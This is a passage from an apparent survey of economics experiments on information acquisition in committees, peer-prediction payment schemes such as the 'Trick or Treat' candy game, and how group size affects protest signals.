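In a 2021 version of the study, *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, Reshidi and colleagues also had subjects decide in advance how much information to gather. These subjects gathered too much, as Bhattacharya and colleagues' subjects did with noisy signals. People were better off gathering evidence step by step, especially under unanimity.

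These experiments find less free riding than the theory of large committees suggests. They also qualify Gerardi and Yariv's advice to keep committees small, because that advice assumes members stop working as soon as continuing is no longer in their interest.

### Paying people to match

Peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium, but it usually also makes it an equilibrium for everyone to give the same answer regardless of what they observed. Miller and colleagues expected people to settle on honesty because raters can seldom communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this on Mechanical Turk with 1,988 players in 861 games.

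Each player in a game received a candy from the same house, which gave out M&M's either 20 or 70 percent of the time and gummy bears otherwise. The players did not know which of the two rates the house used. Each then told a clown which candy he had received, and the clown paid him according to what the others said. Players could not talk to each other, but they could see a summary of past reports. Most games lasted 20 rounds.

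Four payment schemes made honesty an equilibrium. In the first two, a player's pay depended on one other player's report. In the last two, it depended on the reports of all three other players, so the researchers could make unanimous agreement unattractive.

| Scheme | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all always give the same answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% of games ended with everyone saying "M&M's" |
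| Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% ended with everyone saying "gummy bears" |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | None ended with everyone honest |
| Unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | None ended with everyone honest |

Under the third scheme, players who all give the same answer earn $0.80 each. Unanimity cannot last, because any one of them can raise his pay to $0.90 by giving the other answer.

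With the first two schemes, at most about 5 percent of games ended with everyone answering honestly. Players coordinated without talking. Under the second scheme, where both answers paid the same, they usually settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The last two schemes stopped most of the blind agreement but did not make people honest. Under the third, more than half the players used a strategy close to answering at random.

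Other people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds told the truth throughout. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when answering honestly is no harder than answering strategically. The comparison isn't perfect, because those paid a flat rate also had no other players to watch or coordinate with. The players were also given their information, so the experiment doesn't show whether peer prediction can motivate people to find something out. It also doesn't test later schemes that compare answers across several tasks and pay nothing for blind agreement.

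Other trials have been more favourable. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe an anonymous 2012 survey in which John and colleagues asked psychologists about questionable research practices. Those scored with Prelec's Bayesian truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. This suggests greater honesty, since people have little reason to confess falsely, but nobody could check the answers. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online polling platform and found that peer prediction can perform about as well.

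In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes applied several schemes to three million existing assessments from online courses. Such a simulation can show how much pay would vary, but not how students would change their answers if paid this way.

### Poor incentives and poor reasoning

Under the first scheme in the candy game, players earned an average of $1.13 a round, more than the $0.91 they could have expected if everyone had been honest. They understood the scheme well enough to exploit it, so the designer would have had to change what it rewarded rather than explain it better.

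The decision makers in Vespa and Wilson's experiment didn't see how the two headings were connected, even when they had every reason to use the information well. In the last five rounds, they worked with recommendations from earlier rounds, and their choices affected only their own pay. A formula or a computer could combine the headings for them. Vespa and Wilson propose experiments in which a computer plays the decision maker, which would also show whether experts become more truthful when the decision maker responds as the theory prescribes.

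In the committee experiment, averaging the reports encourages members to exaggerate, and once they exaggerate in opposite directions, averaging is a reasonable response. Getting members to reveal all their information would require the harsher punishments in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium.

The largest groups in these experiments had 50 people, while the theorems about large groups describe what happens as group size grows without limit. None of the experiments tests Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite's scrutiny rule, which needs hundreds of people when signals are weak.

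Small departures from the theory can also matter much more in a large group. Under sharp conflict, 82 percent of citizens in the groups of fifty protested after seeing a gold ball and 38 percent after seeing a silver one. Expected turnout was therefore about 32 if the jar was gold and 28 if it was silver, a gap that chance could easily hide. If 10,000 citizens behaved in the same way, about 6,440 would protest if the jar was gold and 5,560 if it was silver, and the policymaker could be almost certain which jar it was. According to the theory, she would learn nothing. Experiments with groups of five and fifty cannot show whether people in a crowd of 10,000 would still respond as strongly to their own signals.
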